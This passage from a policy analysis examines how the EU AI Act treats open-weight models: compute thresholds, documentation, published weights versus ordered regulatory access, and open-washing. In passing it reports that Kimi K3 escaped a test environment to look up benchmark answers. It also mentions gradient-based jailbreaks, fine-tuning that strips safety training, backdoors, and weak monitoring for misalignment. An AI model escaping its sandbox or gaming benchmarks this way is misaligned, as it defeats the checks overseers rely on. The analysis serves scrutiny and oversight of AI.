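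That leaves €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation, a figure The Future Society took from the Commission's estimate for a high-risk AI system. €30,000 is 0.05% of the investment in the €61 million model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, but it chose assumptions that raised its estimate of the burden, including San Francisco salaries.

The same figures support the smaller developers' complaint, because the cost of documentation barely depends on the size of the model. If hardware and energy costs fall in line with compute, as The Future Society assumed, they come to about €1.9 million for a model at 10^23 operations, where the Commission's general-purpose test begins. Documentation at €30,000 would add about 1.6% to that. A volunteer group with donated computing time might not have €30,000 at all.

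Stanford CRFM estimated the cost of the technical work behind each disclosure, excluding lawyers. It rated the cost of reporting compute, energy use and test results as minimal, and that of describing data sources, summarising the data and explaining risks as "some cost". The exemption therefore removes several of the duties with minimal cost but keeps the training data summary, which takes more work. These estimates don't cover appointing an EU representative, and being exempt from that duty may help small developers outside the EU the most.

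Many open projects have already done much of the work of documenting their models. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the parameter counts, training stages and number of training tokens for two Japanese open models, and the models' developers published the complete training configurations. The dense model has 8.59 billion parameters and was trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, which took about 5.4 × 10^23 operations. That is enough compute to make it a general-purpose model under the Commission's test, and about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk. The developers could assemble a large part of a technical file from what they have published.

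The exemption does less to reduce legal uncertainty. Hugging Face's guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* says it can be "difficult to know when and to what extent" the rules apply. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models alongside their papers may be liable under the Act even though it exempts scientific research. A developer has to work through these questions before claiming the exemption, and a small one may spend more on legal advice than it saves on documentation.

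### Whether the threshold catches the open models that matter

The compute threshold has applied to open-weight models from the start. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* listed eight models above it in August 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Since then, the leading open developers have turned to sparse models, which need less compute for their size.

The table applies the Commission's formula, counting only active parameters, to find how many training tokens would take each model to 10^25 operations.

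| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 16 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | 375 billion | 23 billion | 72 trillion |
| LLM-jp-4 (dense) | 8.59 billion | 8.59 billion | 194 trillion |

Kimi K3 has probably crossed the threshold. Sixteen trillion tokens is not much for a leading model in 2026. LLM-jp-4, which has a twelfth as many active parameters, was trained on 10.5 trillion. Moonshot also used extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which counts towards total compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, appears to be the same base model with much more reinforcement learning, so its total should be higher. But Moonshot's announcement gave no figures for compute or training data, as Maier (2026)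 noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Total size alone isn't enough to determine whether other models reach the threshold. Mistral's Large 4, released in October, has about a trillion parameters. If all of them were active, it would reach the threshold after training on 1.7 trillion tokens, but if only 32 billion were active, it would need 52 trillion.

The largest K2-Horizon model is a harder case for the Act. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), when it came out in November it was the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most tests of coding and multi-step software tool use. It beat two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a banking test but trailed closed models in advanced science. Unless its developers used an exceptional amount of data, it falls below the threshold, so the systemic-risk duties would apply only if the Commission designated it.

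Better training methods also make a fixed compute threshold less reliable. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot's changes let Kimi K3 match the previous generation's accuracy in predicting text with about 2.5 times less compute. A developer using the new methods could therefore use about 4 × 10^24 operations to match an older model trained with 10^25, and the Act's presumption about capabilities would not apply.

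The Act's other test, whether a model matches the most advanced ones, may not fill the gap. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about three months on average. A model three months behind does not quite match the most advanced ones, even if it can do everything that worried regulators three months earlier. The Commission can also designate a model for having an equivalent impact, but such an impact is easier to show once people are using the model.

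The open-source exemption probably does not apply to Kimi K3. Its licence requires businesses that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The Commission treats such clauses as disqualifying, so Moonshot would have to provide the documentation even if the model were below the threshold. Willison observed that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight", not "open source".

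### What a developer can still control after release

Publishing a model's weights affects some systemic-risk duties more than others. The developer can still test the model, because it has the same weights as everyone else. It can report incidents it hears about, but it has no logs from copies run on other people's computers. Guarding the weights against theft becomes pointless. If the developer finds a new danger, it can publish a safer version, but users may keep using the old one.

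Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July. In August, the model drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Any changes Moonshot made afterwards could not affect the copies already in use.

An order to withdraw a very large model might still have some effect. Few people can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so most use Kimi K3 through a hosting company. Moonshot's licence gives it contracts with the larger hosts, which it might use to restrict the model if the Commission required it to. A fully open licence would not give it this means of control, so the developers most able to carry out a withdrawal are often those that do not qualify for the exemption. Withdrawing a smaller model would have little effect on the copies people run themselves,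 since many more people own the equipment to run one.

Most of the useful control over an open model therefore comes before publication. Moonshot found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software flaws had grown as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company removed security-related data from two stages of training and compared the results on an in-house test, which gave the model a program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

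The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It is also a better safeguard than a trained refusal, because a downloader would have to teach the model what it never learned. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so the cut offset only a small part of the increase. Moonshot also found that V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, solved 85.7% of the tasks. An attacker can choose that model instead, which limits what one developer's restraint can achieve and is a reason to apply the same rule to all developers.

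Moonshot's defence was that K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison leaves out safeguards, and an attacker may get more from a weaker model that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses. In July the US and UK government AI testing institutes tried Kimi K3 on 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs Chrome's JavaScript. According to TechInformed, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. But the institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which members of the public can't do. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot left Anthropic's and OpenAI's models out of its own tests of K3 because they refused the tasks.

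Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, and the developer can still decide not to publish.

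## Whether published weights serve scrutiny as well as ordered access

The open-source exemption rests partly on Recital 102, which treats publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information as ensuring a high level of transparency. That is fair for the model's behaviour, which outsiders can examine closely once they have the weights, but much less so for how the developer made the model or runs its own hosted version.

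The Act's definition of an open licence has a related gap, because it leaves out the freedom to study how a model works. It requires that people can access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, has a definition of open-source AI that requires that people can use, study, modify and share a system, as *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) sets out.

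*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights and activations, and retrain it. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the developer built and deploys the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

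The paper lists 14 techniques for testing a model. Black-box access allows four, and white-box access allows ten, including those four. The other four need outside-the-box access. They examine the developer's methods, data and code, and fill gaps in the developer's own tests. These counts are only a rough guide, because the paper reviews earlier research and doesn't measure how many problems each technique finds.

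Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access. Outside-the-box access then depends on what else the developer releases, or on what the Commission orders.

| | Public weights | Ordered access |
|---|---|---|
| Run repeated tests unobserved | Yes | Yes, if the Commission has logging switched off |
| Read and change activations | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain the model to probe it | Yes | Yes, if the order covers the weights |
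| Study training code and internal test results | Only if published | Yes, partly through written questions |
| Study training data | Only if published | Uncertain, because the regulation does not name it |
| Test versions without safeguards | Only by retraining the model | Probably, through employee-level access |
| Inspect the live service's hosting and monitoring | No | Yes |
| Who may examine the model | Anyone with enough hardware | The Commission and its experts |
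| What examiners may publish | Whatever they find | Nothing confidential |

### What examiners can do with the weights

An examiner who sees only a model's answers has to guess which prompts might defeat its safeguards. With the weights, the examiner can calculate gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for such prompts. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. Researchers developed the prompts on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones. Open weights therefore also helped outsiders test models whose weights were secret.

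Activations can provide evidence that answers alone can't. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but no number of even-handed answers rules out pandering in another conversation. With the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to detect the user's expressed politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

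Retraining matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. According to research that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. An examiner who tests only the released version may therefore miss what the model will do after others retrain it.

Public weights also remove the time pressure that outside evaluators of closed models face. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. Someone with a copy of the weights can take as long as they like and repeat the test years later on the same file. However, this work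 usually starts after release, when the developer can no longer withhold the model.

Few people can make full use of the published weights of the largest models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion parameters would fill about 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and retraining the model would take far more chips. Most independent researchers would have to rely on a hosting company's API, which normally returns answers but not activations.

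### What the weights leave out

Nobody can extract a full list of a model's training data from its weights. Examiners can use membership inference attacks to test whether a model was trained on a particular text. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) includes these attacks among the techniques available to outside evaluators. A publisher could use one to look for a particular book, but the result wouldn't show what else the developer used or whether it respected rights reservations on other works. The Commission therefore can't properly check an exempt provider's copyright policy or training summary from the weights.

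When outsiders do get the training data, they can find serious problems in it. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content in widely used datasets. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, examined six image generators and found that only Stable Diffusion was open enough for outsiders to audit its datasets. Those audits revealed legal problems as well as misogynistic and pornographic material. These findings are good evidence for open data rather than open weights.

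Some experiments also need model versions that the developer never publishes. For example, Moonshot tested how much removing security-related data had weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro. An outsider with the released weights can measure the remaining hacking ability, but checking the reduction directly also requires the version trained on all the data.

Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for evaluators and matched them to the standards in the Code of Practice. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information, and the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Open-weight models fit this scale poorly because they offer white-box access, but their developers may disclose less than the minimal information. That minimum includes the topics excluded from training, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation),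 a list of safety measures and basic statements about internal tests. An exempt provider does not have to publish most of this.

### Open-washing

Open-washing means marketing a model as open while withholding most of what people would need to scrutinise it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse looked for it in 40 text generators and six image generators. They rated each as open, partly open or closed on 14 dimensions, including training data, source code, documentation and licence, and linked every rating to public evidence. The developers of roughly the bottom third of the text generators shared the weights and little or nothing else. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low, while the most open systems came mainly from research groups.

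Their comparison of two models, both advertised as open source, shows how openness varies. The developers of BloomZ published the code for training, fine-tuning and running the model, and documented its training data in detail. For Llama 2, Meta published only the scripts for running it and described the data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". It also withheld more than a million human judgements it had used to fine-tune the model.

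The ranking measures disclosure, which is not quite the same as how well outsiders can examine a model. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse gave every dimension the same weight, so distributing a model as a software package counts for as much as publishing its training data. An examiner checking whether a model can help with a cyberattack may learn more from a low-ranked model with downloadable weights than from a well-documented one available only through an API.

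Before the Act was final, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worried that an open licence alone would qualify a model for the exemption. The final conditions are somewhat stricter, but a developer can still meet them without releasing its training code or data. Such a release would get the same exemption as BloomZ's much fuller one if both met the licence conditions.

The same researchers now run the European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) introduced to compare models on 15 features. The version of 27 August 2026 covers more than 120 models, including thoroughly documented ones such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. But for about a tenth of the entries, the index lists the base model as unspecified, unknown or undisclosed.

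Experienced users do not seem to be deceived by misleading labels, so they may not need protection from them. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, and found that members debate which releases lack training data or code. They use the models anyway, because a partly open model is still useful for building things. But their willingness to use these models is not evidence that regulators can do without the missing data or code.

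### What ordered access adds and what it costs

While lobbying on a draft of the Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways than direct source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated, and the final Article 92 does name source code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better argument for testing inputs and outputs. It defends this black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A company's chatbot may have filters and hidden instructions that are missing from its downloadable weights, so testing the weights alone could misrepresent how the product behaves.

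A regulator can order access to both the live service and the model behind it, and could then check whether the two match. Tlaie and Farrell warn that a developer might give remote evaluators a cleaned-up substitute, and suggest comparing digital fingerprints of the files. With public weights, anyone can check that two examiners tested the same file, but checking that the company runs that file for its customers requires access to its servers.

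An evaluator with deep access to a closed model could leak its weights or have them stolen, a risk that does not arise when the weights are already public. Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations at the developer's premises but thought these unworkable without an international agreement, since governments might fear espionage. They found the technical alternatives immature in 2025. Computing on encrypted data was far from ready for large language models, and nobody knew whether secure hardware enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

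Casper and colleagues were more optimistic about on-site work. They cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The AI Office has far fewer people for evaluations.

The Commission has warned that providers that don't follow the Code of Practice may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A developer that publishes its model's weights but hasn't signed the code could therefore receive more requests than a closed developer that has.

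### Negotiated access to Anthropic

The Commission has not announced any order for access, so the nearest evidence comes from companies that voluntarily give outsiders access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that this access is at the developer's discretion and remains very limited for internals, source code and training data. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study by METR, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI and is one of the main outside evaluators. The study, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Published weights would not be enough to assess those risks, even for Meta, which has released many models, because the risks also depend on what the company lets its agents do and how it monitors them.

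In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed for METR Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They thought the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

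The reviewers therefore changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring because of private information that they could not have found in the model's weights. But because they had only a document that Anthropic had written about itself, they could judge its reasoning but not whether its evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

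METR had much fuller access, including to extensive unpublished data, for two assessments it published on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public can't fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions, to keep confidential information from competitors.

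Under an order from the Commission, by contrast, the provider could not veto the findings, and the evaluators could test the model and its infrastructure instead of relying on the company's account. But the public might learn even less than it did from METR. The implementing regulation's articles on evaluations do not require the Commission to publish results, and its experts must not disclose confidential information.

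### Government tests of downloadable models

Governments can test an open-weight model without using legal powers. When the US and UK AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed models in July 2026, they could have retrained the open model to remove its safeguards, but they needed the developers' cooperation to switch off the closed models' safeguards. The results showed that Kimi K3 was much worse than the best closed models at exploiting browser flaws, but could not show which parts of Moonshot's training explained the gap or how well the company monitored its own service for attackers.

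EU bodies began similar work in the autumn. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) said the purpose was to assess the capabilities and limitations of different technologies, as part of the EU's response to cybersecurity risks from AI. Because the agencies run the models on their own machines, they don't need to send prompts to the developers, who therefore can't learn the test questions or see sensitive data.

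These tests can show how well a model performs and how easily someone can misuse it. They are less suited to ruling out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues note that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors. Agencies with the weights can also search the gradients for suspicious patterns, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor. With the training data, they could look for planted examples directly, but downloading the model doesn't give them that data.

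### Many examiners or one office

Supporters of openness can point to Casper and colleagues' observation that most academic research on evaluating AI has used models whose weights, data and methods were public. Many of the techniques that the AI Office would use on a closed model therefore come from work on open ones. Independent examiners also need no permission to study an open model, and they can publish their results for others to check. With a closed model, they may lose access halfway through. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse report that many research teams relied on OpenAI's davinci models until the company withdrew them, which put the reproducibility of much of that research at risk.

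The programmers' saying that many eyeballs make all bugs shallow, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld recall, applies less well to weights than to code. A programmer can read source code and often see why it fails, but the weights are billions of numbers, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld call a model's "most inscrutable component". A small, obscure model may also get no scrutiny even after it is published, and outside researchers cannot make its developer answer questions or fix the problems they find.

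Scrutiny through published weights and scrutiny through ordered access can reinforce each other. Under Article 89 of the Act, a company that builds products on a model can lodge a reasoned complaint with the AI Office if it believes the model's provider has broken the rules. If the model's weights are public, the company can first test its suspicion and attach the results, which the AI Office can reproduce without asking the provider for anything. The Commission could then limit its written questions and any order for access to what it cannot learn from the weights.
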